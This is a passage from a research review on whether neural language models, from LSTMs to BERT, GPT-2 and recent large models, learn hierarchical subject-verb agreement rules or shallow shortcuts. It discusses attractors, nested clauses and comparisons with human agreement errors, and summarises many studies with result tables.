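A single Transformer can also contain both rules. After 15,000 training steps, one that was learning to form questions followed the hierarchical rule 30% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of its attention heads, without changing any other weights, and the resulting network always followed the hierarchical rule. When they switched off a different set of heads, it always followed the linear rule. The procedure failed on networks with random weights, so it had not created the rules itself. Both rules remained in the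 network for most of its training, even as its overall behaviour became more hierarchical.

### Which sentences teach the hierarchical rule?

Qin and colleagues held the architecture and objective constant and changed the training sentences. In some, a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinets are here". In others, a relative clause separated them, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". Both sentences fit both the hierarchical and the linear rule, because "keys" and "cabinets" are plural. The researchers varied the share of sentences with relative clauses from 5% to 95%, kept the total number of sentences the same, and trained 50 Transformers on each mixture.

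Every Transformer was perfect on new sentences that fit both rules. When only 5% of the training sentences had relative clauses, most did worse than chance on test sentences with prepositional phrases, and about as well as chance on those with relative clauses. As the share rose towards 50%, most came to follow the hierarchical rule in both constructions. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that a relative clause contains its own verb, so the network has to track two subject-verb pairs, which a tree describes more efficiently than word order does.

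Relative clauses in which the main subject also controls the inner verb had the strongest effect. In "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", both verbs agree with "keys". A network could get such sentences right with another shortcut, copying the number of the previous verb. That shortcut cannot explain the whole effect, because accuracy also rose on sentences like those beginning "The keys to the cabinet", which have no earlier verb to copy.

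Even with identical training sentences, runs could end differently. Qin and colleagues measured how much each network's test accuracy fluctuated during training by averaging the change between successive checkpoints:

TV = (1/T) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|,

where T is the number of checkpoints and Accₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t. In question formation, the stable runs ended near either 0% or 100%, and the unstable ones finished in between. Agreement across prepositional phrases showed a similar pattern. An average of 75% may therefore describe hardly any of the networks behind it, and a comparison of two architectures based on a few runs each could easily reverse with different random seeds.

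Direct evidence for the hierarchical rule can outweigh a recurrent network's preference for the linear one. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on tense reinflection and question formation together, using "do" and "does" in both tasks. It scored 99% on agreement, compared with 4% when trained on tense reinflection alone. The question data happened to include sentences such as "My zebras by the yak do read", which show that the verb agrees with the subject. McCoy and colleagues therefore did not count the improvement as transfer of hierarchical structure from one task to the other. The result still suggests why an LSTM can do well on Wikipedia sentences despite preferring the nearest noun in these experiments.

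### Does a stack help?

A network could use a stack to store the subject's number while it reads the words that follow. In "The keys to the cabinet", it could add "plural" to the stack at "keys", add "singular" at "cabinet", and remove "singular" once the prepositional phrase is complete. "Plural" would then be on top when the verb comes.

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* compares recurrent networks and Transformers with and without two kinds of stack. The simpler kind is the superposition stack. At each word, the network assigns weights to adding an item, removing the top item and leaving the stack unchanged, and the new stack is the weighted average of the three results. The other kind, the nondeterministic stack, tracks many possible sequences of operations at once, so the network does not have to commit to one analysis of an unfinished sentence.

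All the networks had about 200,000 parameters and trained as language models, without syntax trees. The table gives the percentage of test sentences in which the networks followed the hierarchical rule, averaged over five runs. In the "do" version of the task, the network only has to choose between "do" and "does".

| Network | Original task | "Do" version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8.6 | 14.5 |
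| With a superposition stack | 4.8 | 37.0 |
| With a nondeterministic stack | 6.2 | 47.6 |
| With two nondeterministic stacks | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| LSTM | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| LSTM with a nondeterministic stack | 24.3 | 0.7 |

One stack of either kind helped the Transformer in the "do" version, but even the best network in that version followed the linear rule slightly more often than the hierarchical one (52.3%). Stacks made little difference to Transformers in the original task. Stacks helped much more in question formation, where the Transformer with one nondeterministic stack produced the whole correct question 32% of the time, compared with 0.5% without a stack.

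The LSTM scores are weak evidence of any preference, because the LSTMs had not learned the task. They wrote less than 5% of familiar sentences correctly in full, whereas the Transformers wrote at least 98% correctly. The 24.3% score also had a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. The study attributes the LSTMs' failure to their fixed-size state, which makes it hard to copy a sentence accurately. Tran and colleagues had expected this same bottleneck to help with structure.

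### Does recurrence predict the choice of rule?

The results on the original agreement task vary more within each architecture than between the two.

| Network | Training | Follows the subject |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM or GRU without attention | Output only, stopped early | 4% |
| GRU built on correct syntax trees | Output only, stopped early | 94% |
| Transformer, 200,000 parameters | Language model, stopped early | 9% |
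| Larger Transformer | Language model, stopped early | Just under 50% |
| Larger Transformer | Language model, 300,000 steps | About 80% |

Recurrence alone does not predict hierarchical generalisation. Ordinary recurrent networks followed the linear rule even when they had to compress the whole sentence, and the recurrent network that succeeded relied on correct trees. Transformers reached about 80% without recurrence or trees, though only with favourable training.

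The recurrent networks never had the same favourable training, so these results do not show that Transformers prefer hierarchical rules more strongly. McCoy and colleagues trained their recurrent networks only to produce the output, and stopped training early. The LSTMs in the stack study were trained as language models, but their training also stopped early and they failed on familiar sentences. The closest comparison is the GRU of Ahuja and colleagues, which followed the hierarchical rule after long training as a language model, but on questions rather than agreement. None of these studies trained an LSTM for that long as a language model on the ambiguous agreement task, so it is unclear whether it would also switch from making the verb agree with the nearest noun to making it agree with the subject.

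## Can a model score well without tracking sentence structure?

A model can score well without tracking sentence structure when the score is an average over ordinary text, because the verb usually agrees with the nearest noun. Some Transformers also score far above chance on sentences where the obvious shortcuts fail, so no single rule about word order can explain their success. But their accuracy depends on which verb a test uses, how common that verb is and whether the sentence makes sense, even though the grammatical rule depends on none of these.

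### How the wrong rule can score 95%

Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences, and in 50 of them the last noun before the verb is an attractor. A model that always makes the verb agree with the last noun before it gets only those 50 wrong, so it scores 95%. A second model that always finds the head of the subject, but gets its number wrong in 5% of all sentences, also scores 95%. On the 50 sentences with attractors, however, the first model scores 0% and the second about 95%.

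If p is the share of hard sentences in the test, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on easy sentences + p × accuracy on hard sentences.

If the nearest-noun rule fails on 5% of sentences (p = 5%), a model that gets all the easy sentences right but only 40% of the hard ones scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 97%. This is two points higher than the nearest-noun rule, which scores 1 − p = 95%, even though the model does worse than guessing on the sentences where structure matters. On a test with p = 30%, the nearest-noun rule would score only 70%. The noun-only networks of Linzen and colleagues did well overall largely because p is so small in ordinary text.

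### Which rules still work on sentences with attractors?

Scoring sentences with attractors separately reveals whether a model matches the verb to the nearest noun, but models that use other simple rules can still score well. The table applies three of these rules to four constructions. The last example comes from *Collocational bootstrapping*.

| Words before the verb | Nearest noun | First noun | Last noun with no preposition before its article |
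|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | wrong | right | right |
| The farmer that the parents love | wrong | right | wrong |
| The bankers knew the officer | right | wrong | right |
| By the climbers the driver by the writers | wrong | wrong | right |

The hierarchical rule is right in every row. No single row rules out all three shortcuts, but the second and third together do. A model could still pass both by switching rules, for example by using the first noun after "that" and the nearest noun otherwise. It would still be using "that" as a sign of structure.

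Scoring every verb in the sentence can also expose the first-noun rule. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", the first noun gives the right form of "swims" but the wrong form of "love". Ahuja and colleagues point out that the rule can score 100% on the main verbs in their agreement task. It scores only 33% when every verb has to be right, and their Transformers did substantially better than 33%.

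In *Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (2023), Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé measured how well rules that don't track sentence structure work on real text. They collected 27,582 sentences from French books in which a relative clause beginning with "que" separates the subject from its verb, as in the French for "The cats that Noûr likes a lot play in the garden".

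| Rule or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nearest word marked for number | 66.9% |
| Most common number among the preceding words | 75.9% |
| Nearest noun | 77.5% |
| First noun | 83.7% |
| Noun before the nearest "que" | 91.6% |
| LSTM | 94.3% |
| Transformer | 98.9% |

The "que" rule scored within three points of the LSTM. On another kind of French agreement, between a past participle and its object, the same rule scored 95.7%, higher than even the Transformer's 94.6%.

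Li and colleagues then used a method from *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?* (2021) to sort the subject-verb sentences by how many of the five rules gave the right answer. The Transformer scored 99.6% where all five rules worked and 94.1% on the 269 sentences where none did. A model that followed any of these rules, or switched between them, would score 0% on those 269 sentences, so the rules cannot explain the Transformer's success. The LSTM scored below 50% on the same sentences, which suggests that it often relied on the rules.

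However, 96% of the verbs in that hardest group were plural, and the LSTM was much worse at plural verbs in general, so a preference for singular forms may explain part of its failure. The comparison is also weak evidence about architecture because, although both networks were trained on the same 90 million tokens of French Wikipedia, the Transformer had more parameters and 16 layers to the LSTM's two.

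### Does the choice of verb matter?

Most agreement tests fix one verb per sentence, or a handful. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, by Newman and colleagues, shows how this can mislead in either direction. Suppose that only two verbs can follow "The keys to the cabinet", and a model gives their four forms these probabilities:

- are 0.60, is 0.10
- exist 0.10, exists 0.20

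A test that uses only "are" and "is" gives the model full marks. Counting both verbs equally gives 50%, because the model prefers "exists" to "exist". If the model wrote the next word itself, it would choose a correct form 70% of the time. For a larger set of verbs, this last measure is

Σ P(correct form) / Σ [P(correct form) + P(wrong form)],

where each sum runs over all the verbs.

Newman and colleagues applied all three measures to four Transformers, using about 1,000 verbs for each. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL, a left-to-right model, as percentages.

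| Construction | A few fixed verbs | All verbs equally | Weighted by the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 86 | 90 |
| Second clause | 89 | 65 | 96 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 96 | 76 | 84 |
| Across a subject relative clause | 97 | 77 | 82 |
| Across an object relative clause | 99 | 89 | 95 |

The drop in simple sentences is partly an artefact, because "experience" after "The officer" could be a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". Newman and colleagues note that this problem disappears when a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb, so it cannot explain the 20-point drop across prepositional phrases. The test uses about a thousand verbs, so a model cannot reach its score by memorising the forms of a few common ones. But a model that has learned the rule independently of the words should score about the same in the first two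 columns.

Some verbs are harder partly because they are rare. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT from scratch many times on Wikipedia text to control how often it encountered 60 chosen verbs. They removed every sentence with those verbs, then put back a fixed number, from 1 to 10,000 for each form. Errors fell steadily as the number rose. A blog post about the work, *Evaluating Syntactic Abilities of Language Models* (Wei and Garrette, 2021), reports that BERT needed about 100 examples to use a verb reliably.

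BERT filled in missing words about equally well overall at the two extremes (59.91% and 59.96%), so a general measure of prediction would not have revealed the effect.

In a second set of experiments, Wei and colleagues kept the number of examples of one verb form constant and varied the number for the other. Errors on the first form rose as the other became more common. Such imbalances also occur in the unaltered text, where "combat", which is also a noun, appears 102 times as often as "combats". On nonce sentences, BERT trained on the unaltered text made errors in 2.2% of cases when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and in 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common.

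BERT's errors on rare verbs and on verbs with one dominant form seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained classifiers on BERT's internal states to identify whether the subject and the verb were singular or plural. For rare verbs, the classifiers often failed to identify the verb's number, so BERT may have learned the rule but not which form it required. For verbs with one dominant form, the classifiers did no worse than usual, yet BERT still predicted the dominant form. Wei and colleagues could not determine whether BERT had learned the rule and frequency overrode it, or had not learned the rule for these verbs.

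### Do the sentences have to make sense?

*Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) combined two earlier tests by generating nonce sentences for each of Marvin and Linzen's constructions. Examples are "The gift in the origins reflects" and "The passion that identifies the sellers binds". Every noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor.

BERT-Base did almost as well on these sentences as on meaningful ones when no attractor intervened. When a prepositional phrase or relative clause containing an attractor came between the subject and the verb, its accuracy fell close to 50%. The nearest-noun rule would score 0% on those sentences, so BERT was not simply following it. BERT may have been guessing, or using the nearest-noun rule about half the time and the correct rule the other half.

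Accuracy also fell on the second clause of sentences such as "The prisons insist the surprise happens", where the subject is right next to its verb. It recovered when Lasri and colleagues added "that" before the clause, so the difficulty was probably in recognising where the clause began.

They also took Wikipedia sentences with the same constructions and replaced one word at a time with another of the same category and number. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject had little effect on BERT's performance. Replacing the verb, or a word close to it inside the embedded phrase, could hurt performance much more, although none of these changes affects which verb form is correct. BERT's success on such sentences therefore depended partly on familiar wording near the verb.

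These results seem to conflict with BERT's score of 83% on Gulordava and colleagues' nonce sentences, but most of those sentences had no attractor. Wei and colleagues also found about 83% accuracy on nonce sentences. They replaced only the subject and the verb, which left most of the other words in a natural order.

Li and colleagues' French Transformer scored 95.5% on nonce versions of its test sentences, only 3.4 points below its score on the originals. French articles may explain some of the difference from BERT, because "les" marks even an unfamiliar noun as plural, while English "the" does not. The French result rules out word associations as the main source of the model's success, but it does not show that an English model would do as well.

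In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between two verb forms in meaningful and meaningless sentences, and analysed responses from 270 participants. People also did worse on the meaningless sentences, in every construction except the simplest. BERT's accuracy fell further than theirs when there was an attractor. Some sensitivity to meaning is therefore compatible with knowing the grammar, although BERT was more sensitive than people were.

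*Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted from paying attention to morphosyntax* (Chaves and Richter, 2021) uses sentences in which the subject is next to its verb and irrelevant clauses come before both, such as "The engineers handling the asbestos removal from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset". Matching the verb to the nearest noun before it always gives the right form in these sentences, so that rule cannot cause any errors.

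BERT-Large was perfect on "The lawyer ___ upset". But when two or more levels of clauses came before a singular subject, the model no longer reliably gave singular verbs a higher probability than plural ones, except for forms of "be". Two GPT-2 models, which received only the words before the verb, gave the correct form a higher probability at every level. They can't have done this by matching the verb to the first noun, because that noun often had the wrong number.

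In a harder version, several clauses separated the subject from its verb, as in "it was the cousin who people believe I think you said you thought ___ upset", and another long clause came in front. The table gives accuracy for each verb.

| Verb | BERT-Large | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| be | 80% | 100% |
| seem | 68% | 100% |
| sound | 65% | 87% |
| look | 56% | 82% |
| get | 53% | 92% |
| become | 50% | 72% |

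People chose the right form of "be" in 77% of these sentences, so BERT performed at a human level on that verb. Chaves and Richter argue that a model that had learned a true grammatical rule would not do so badly on the others. But sequences like "X said Y seems" are 100 to 1,000 times rarer than "X said Y is", so some of the errors may reflect the same difficulty with improbable verbs that Newman and colleagues found.

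### How averages hide a change of rule

A model can switch from one wrong rule to another without changing its average score. For example, a test might have equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, each followed equally often by a singular or plural noun. A model that always chooses "is" will be right whenever the subject is singular, and so score 50%. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will be right whenever that noun and the subject are both singular or both plural, which is also 50% of the time.

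Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found something close to this in real training runs. They tested Transformers with 14 to 410 million parameters at many points during training, using ten random seeds for each size, and plotted a separate curve for each combination of subject and intervening noun.

At first the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are". With other verbs they favored the plural, the more common form ("admire" rather than "admires"). Between about 128 and 512 training steps, accuracy on "are" after plural nouns rose sharply, but accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun fell just as sharply, because the models had begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. After that, accuracy rose in every condition. Average accuracy improved little until steps 256 to 512, when much of this change was already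 under way.

Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how common each word is, then which pairs of words occur together, and then longer sequences. If so, a model may use the nearest-noun rule before it learns a better one, and a test early in training might not show what the architecture can learn. The study covers only English sentences with prepositional phrases, and Michaelov and Arnett describe it as exploratory.

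### What can the shortcuts not explain?

The simplest way a model could score well without grammar is to memorize which verb forms occur with which nouns. Wei and colleagues tested for this by separating subject-verb pairs that had occurred in the same training sentence from pairs that never had. The table gives error rates for BERT and for a rule that always picks the more common verb form.

| Test sentences | BERT, familiar pairs | BERT, new pairs | More common form, new pairs |
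|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.3% | 8.8% | 39.0% |
| Nonce | 15.6% | 17.6% | 50.0% |

Memorized subject-verb pairs would not help with new ones, so BERT must have learned something about singular and plural words as groups. The design does not rule out a word-order rule, because a model could apply "agree with the nearest noun" to new pairs just as easily.

Hobbs and McCoy, in *Collocational bootstrapping*, tested both explanations at once. They trained small Transformers on 12,000 artificial sentences in which all the nouns had the same number, so the nearest noun, the first noun and the subject always gave the same answer. What they varied was how predictable each verb's subject was. The probability of a verb's r-th most common subject was

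f(r) = K / r^α,

where K makes the probabilities add up to one. Each verb had 30 possible subjects in training. With α = 0 they were all equally likely, at about 3% each. With α = 1.4 the most common one accounted for about 41% of cases, and with α = 3 for about 83%.

The hardest test used sentences such as "By the climbers the driver by the writers hunts", with attractors on both sides of the subject and nouns that had never occurred with that verb in training. At low values of α, the models failed on attractors because the verb was no more strongly associated with its subject than with the other nouns in the training data. At high values, they failed on new noun-verb pairs because they had learned specific pairings. Around α = 1.4, they were almost perfect.

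Hobbs and McCoy then analysed what adults say to children and found a best-fitting value of 1.43. They caution against reading much into the match, because their sentences were so artificial. Even so, the experiment changes how to interpret a model's dependence on particular words. The model may be using associations between nouns and verbs to discover which noun the verb agrees with, rather than as a substitute for the rule.

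Remembered pairs, the nearest-noun rule and the first-noun rule cannot explain success on the hardest test. The rule "agree with the noun that has no preposition before its article" could, because it gives the right answer in every test sentence without referring to larger phrases. Ruling it out would require test sentences with relative clauses.

*Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) estimated how much each input word contributed to the choice of verb by Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. The network used several kinds of words, including other verbs and the word "and", but its success depended on identifying the subject. In sentences with object relative clauses, where it could not identify the subject, it was only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that the LSTM succeeded through cues unrelated to the subject, at least in the constructions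 it handled well.

Invented nouns allow the strictest control over what a model has learned about a word. Studdiford and Misra taught their models new nouns from pictures, adjusting only the vectors for those words. The models had no access to the words' spelling. The models' above-chance agreement scores therefore cannot come from word endings or from verbs that had occurred with the new nouns.

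However, the models could still have been matching the verb to the first noun, because every test sentence began with its subject and all the attractors came after it in prepositional phrases. If they had used only this rule, they would have scored the same with three attractors as with none, but their accuracy fell with each one added.

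## What do nested clauses and human errors add?

A clause inside the subject makes the agreement test harder because a model then has two subjects to match with two verbs. An LSTM and several Transformers could handle a single long-distance pair but fell below chance on the inner verb of some nested sentences, where people stayed slightly above chance. Larger Transformers matched or beat people once their prompts included a few examples. Models and people make partly similar errors, but these can have different causes.

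### Two numbers in the right order

Remembering the first noun is enough to choose the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet by the door", however many prepositional phrases are added. The nested clause in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red" also requires remembering "man", because "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys".

| Words | Numbers still needed afterwards | Correct verb form |
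|---|---|---|
| The keys | plural | |
| that the man | plural, singular | |
| near the cabinets | plural, singular | |
| holds | plural | singular, from "man" |
| are | none | plural, from "keys" |

The model must use the number of "man" before the number of "keys", although it read "keys" first. Agreeing with either the first noun or the nearest noun would produce "hold", which is wrong. A model that replaced the stored number of "keys" with that of "man" would correctly predict "holds" but would no longer have the number it needs to predict "are".

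Linguists call this center embedding because one clause is in the middle of another. Qin and colleagues explain that English clauses otherwise branch to the right, with each new clause added at the end. In right-branching sentences, a reader can finish with one subject before the next appears.

English has only singular and plural, so agreement cannot show whether a model has confused two singular subjects. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) avoids this problem by using verb meaning. A model should give "The painting that the artist painted deteriorated" a higher probability than "The painting that the artist deteriorated painted". Both sentences contain the same words, so the difference in probability depends on the order of the verbs.

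### An LSTM and 61 Italian speakers

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested Gulordava and colleagues' Italian LSTM and 61 Italian-speaking students. Earlier work had found that very few units in such a network carry grammatical number over long distances, so the researchers expected the network to handle one long-distance subject-verb pair at a time but not two.

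They used four types of sentence to separate the effect of nesting from the effect of distance. The table shows performance on the second subject's verb when the two subjects differed in number.

| Type | Example in translation | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Almost no errors | Few errors |
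| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | Many errors, but above chance | More errors |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Below chance | Slightly above chance |

In the successive sentences, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject, so the network never has to store the grammatical number of two subjects at once. In the long nested sentences, it usually made the inner verb agree with the main subject. It did better than chance on the main verb, although that verb is farther from its subject.

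A shortage of training text is not an obvious explanation. The LSTM learned from about 80 million words, whereas Lakretz and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years.

The students read each sentence one word at a time, at half a second per word, and then judged whether it was correct. Failing to report a wrong verb counted as an error. Like the LSTM, they made more errors on the inner verb than on the main one, and in the hardest condition they were only just better than chance (p = 0.028). For the LSTM, having two subjects that differed in number did more harm when the inner verb was further from its subject, but the students showed no significant increase.

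Chance performance is harder to define for people in this task, because a student who tends to answer "correct" when unsure can miss more than half of the wrong verbs despite knowing the grammar.

Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the LSTM lacks a genuinely recursive procedure, which would treat each new level of nesting the same way. They also suggested that the LSTM may differ from people only in degree. It handles one long-distance subject-verb pair and fails on two, while people handle two and would probably fail on three.

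### Three more words

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the nested tests with Transformers. The English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that also uses the words on both sides of a gap. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short sentences, such as "holds" in "The keys that the man holds are". Adding a phrase such as "near the cabinet" after "man" reduced accuracy on "holds" to below chance for some combinations of singular and plural nouns.

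Each of the three nouns in the long sentences can be singular or plural, which gives eight combinations. The GPT-2 models fell below chance in only one, plural-singular-plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". RoBERTa and an English LSTM also fell below chance in the reverse combination, singular-plural-singular.

The combination on which GPT-2 fell below chance has several possible causes of error. The first and nearest nouns are plural but the verb's subject is singular, and these models generally made more errors on singular subjects. In "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", the first and nearest nouns are again misleading, but a general preference for plural verbs would favor the correct verb. GPT-2 did not fall below chance there, so such a preference probably contributed to its failure on the other combination.

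Distance was not the main difficulty, since all the left-to-right English models did better than chance on the outer verb, which is farther from its subject than the inner verb is. In the long example, seven words separate "keys" from "are", and only three separate "man" from "holds". The short paths between words in a Transformer did not guarantee success even over those three words.

The researchers also tested two Italian Transformers, which scored below chance on the outer verb even in short nested sentences. The researchers attribute these scores to inadequate training, so these models add little to the comparison with Italian speakers.

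### Did people and models take the same test?

Lampinen (2024) objected that the comparison favoured people. In Lappin's summary of the argument, people received instructions, while the Transformers received only the test sentences. The students in the Italian experiment also practised on 40 sentences before each of two sessions, and they received feedback after every answer.

Lampinen therefore tested Chinchilla, a left-to-right Transformer from DeepMind, on short and long nested sentences of varying complexity, with either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and better in the more complex cases. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the structures. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples. The two-example prompt contained less information than the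 instructions people had received.

The test measures which verb form a model predicts by default, unless the prompt includes examples that show what kind of sentence to expect, in which case it measures whether the model can then choose the right form. The human experiment measured how well people detect wrong verbs after practice and with continuing feedback. Millière reports that even after training, people seem to be near chance the first few times they encounter the hardest structures, so their untrained performance may be no better than GPT-2's.

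A network can hardly learn English agreement from a few examples, so Chinchilla must have acquired most of the ability in training. The examples could have taught it a single fixed rule, such as "match the first verb to the second noun", but this is less likely because Lampinen varied the complexity of the nesting. GPT-2's low scores are therefore poor evidence that Transformers cannot handle nested agreement, though they show that a model can do well on simpler sentences without doing well on nested ones.

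### Deeper nesting and plausible meanings

Hardt (2025) tested deeper center embedding and found that GPT-4 maintained its accuracy up to three or four levels, according to *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025). Hardt did not investigate whether GPT-4 relied on structure or meaning. For example, in "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model can guess who did what from what dogs and cats typically do.

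Madhusudan and colleagues therefore wrote implausible sentences with the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, plus a reasoning version of each, on comprehension questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% at one level to between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference at the first two levels, but by the sixth the models scored over 9 points higher on plausible sentences.

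Some differences were larger than that average. Claude's median gap across 36 combinations of depth and question type was 26.8 points. On questions about the consequences of an action, however, plausibility lowered the models' scores. Some questions, such as those that ask for the events that led to an action, require more than parsing, so the low scores at six levels do not directly measure how many subject-verb pairs a model can track. Plausibility had no consistent effect on people, but only 24 took part, with three for each sentence.

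Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, addressed the problem of practice more directly. Each participant answered a question about just one test sentence, after two practice items. The models' prompts contained examples of the task but none of the difficult structures. On sentences with two levels of nesting, people answered 32.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 98%. Other models varied widely. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters scored 20%, and the largest Llama model scored 88%.

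GPT-5 thus did not need examples of center embedding in its prompt. However, the questions were only about the innermost clause. After "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", the question was "Who did the student like?". The words "the teacher that the student liked" contain the answer, so a model can answer without connecting "man" to "sat". The agreement test on both verbs is stricter in this respect.

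### Where people go wrong

People also make attraction errors in simple sentences. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) describes a 1991 experiment by Bock and Miller in which participants heard the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", then repeated and completed it. They made many more agreement errors when the beginning contained an attractor.

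Plural attractors cause more errors than singular ones. People are more likely to write "The key to the cabinets are" than "The keys to the cabinet is". Lakretz and colleagues cite studies that found this asymmetry in English, Italian, Spanish, French and Russian.

Human errors also depend on sentence structure. Bock and Cutting (1992) found somewhat fewer errors after "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers" than after "The demo tape from the popular rock singers". The relative clause is more complex, but a noun inside it seems to interfere less with agreement. In another experiment, with phrases like "the threat to the presidents of the companies", the noun closer to the subject interfered more than the one closer to the verb. Someone who matched the verb to the nearest noun would show the opposite pattern.

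Linzen and Leonard compared people's agreement errors with those of LSTMs trained on number prediction. They had 384 people choose between "is" and "are" after sentence fragments, under three levels of time pressure. Both people and LSTMs made more errors with attractors, especially plural ones. But people made slightly fewer errors when the attractor was in a relative clause, while the LSTMs made many more. In the LSTMs' worst condition, networks with 50 units had an error rate of 30%, and those with 1,000 units had one of 24%. The difference for people was significant at only one level of time pressure when the researchers analysed each level separately.

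A second experiment used fragments such as "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". For people, only the number of "worms" had a significant effect on errors. The LSTMs made more errors when both "worms" and "trees" were plural than when only "worms" was.

The LSTMs' errors came partly from treating relative clauses as short. Linzen and Leonard tested this by lengthening "The lion that the tigers" to "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers". The next verb has to agree with "tigers", the word just before it, but as the clause got longer, the networks more often gave the verb the number of "lion", apparently because they treated the clause as finished. The same tendency helped with the main verb, which comes after the clause's verb "ate" and agrees with "lion", so errors on the main verb decreased as the clause got longer.

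When the phrases were reversed, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms", the assumption made the LSTMs' errors less like people's. The noun in the relative clause interfered most with the LSTMs because the clause was now next to the verb, whereas people are most affected by the noun closest to the subject. In the original order, the noun in the relative clause was also the one closest to the subject, so people and LSTMs made similar errors for different reasons.

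### Do Transformers make human-like errors?

Lasri and colleagues found that constructions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for BERT. Human accuracy statistically accounted for 61% of the variation in BERT's accuracy on meaningful sentences and 65% on meaningless ones, although the comparison covered only nine constructions.

Removing meaning from the sentences hurt BERT mainly when they contained attractors. People also had trouble with complex sentences that had no attractor between the subject and verb, such as those that tested the verb inside a relative clause. Lasri and colleagues suggest that BERT could rely on nearby words in these cases, while people had to process the whole sentence.

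*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, a March 2026 study by von der Malsburg and Padó, used reading times instead of choices between verbs. People normally slow down at an ungrammatical verb, but they slow down less after a matching attractor. They read "were" faster in "The key to the cabinets were rusty" than in "The key to the cabinet were rusty". The researchers compared this with the verb's surprisal in eleven left-to-right Transformers:

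surprisal = −log₂ P(verb | preceding words).

A less probable verb has higher surprisal and should take longer to read.

With prepositional phrases, the models followed the main human pattern. A plural attractor after a singular subject reduced the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits on average, making that verb about five times as probable (2^2.4 ≈ 5.3). A singular attractor after a plural subject reduced it by only about 0.4 bits. This smaller reduction was still significant in nine of the eleven models, whereas the human experiment had found no significant effect.

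The models no longer matched the human pattern with object relative clauses such as "The marines who the officer wants to promote", where the main subject is the potential source of interference. Most models showed the expected effect for the wrong verb "want" after "officer". But ten of the eleven also gave the correct "want" a higher probability after "The marine who the officers" than after "The marines who the officers". Both nouns in the second fragment are plural, so interference from the singular "marine" should have made "want" less likely in the first. No model reproduced the whole human pattern, and the two Gemma 3 models, among the newest tested, deviated most.

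The study covered models with up to 4 billion parameters, so its results may not hold for the largest models. But the results show that a good match on phrases like "to the cabinets" is weak evidence of a good match on nested clauses.

### Structure, shortcuts or limited memory?

An attraction error is weak evidence either against knowledge of structure or for human-like structure, since people who know the rule make such errors, and so would a model that sometimes matched the verb to the nearest noun. Comparing errors across constructions is more informative. In these comparisons, both LSTMs and Transformers differ from people most clearly on relative clauses.

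Even the difficulty with plural attractors that humans and networks share may have different causes. Lakretz and colleagues trained 19 more Italian LSTMs and found that all 20 networks had more trouble with singular attractors, whereas Italian speakers have more trouble with plural ones. Lakretz and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the models' preference may depend on verb endings. English marks the singular verb with an extra ending, while Italian marks the plural. That would explain why English language models prefer plural verbs, without requiring any resemblance to human memory. The explanation fits Linzen and Leonard's networks less well, because they predicted only "singular" or "plural" rather than a verb form.

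For people, limited memory explains much of the difficulty with nesting. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) discusses "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". Such sentences get gradually harder with each level of embedding, and a pronoun in the innermost clause can change the difficulty. If English grammar simply prohibited them, they should all be equally unacceptable. The paper argues that current language models offer no good explanation for this gradual pattern, because they do not separate knowledge of grammar from the limits on using it. Lampinen's results complicate that argument, since a short prompt revealed an ability that the default predictions of earlier models had not shown.

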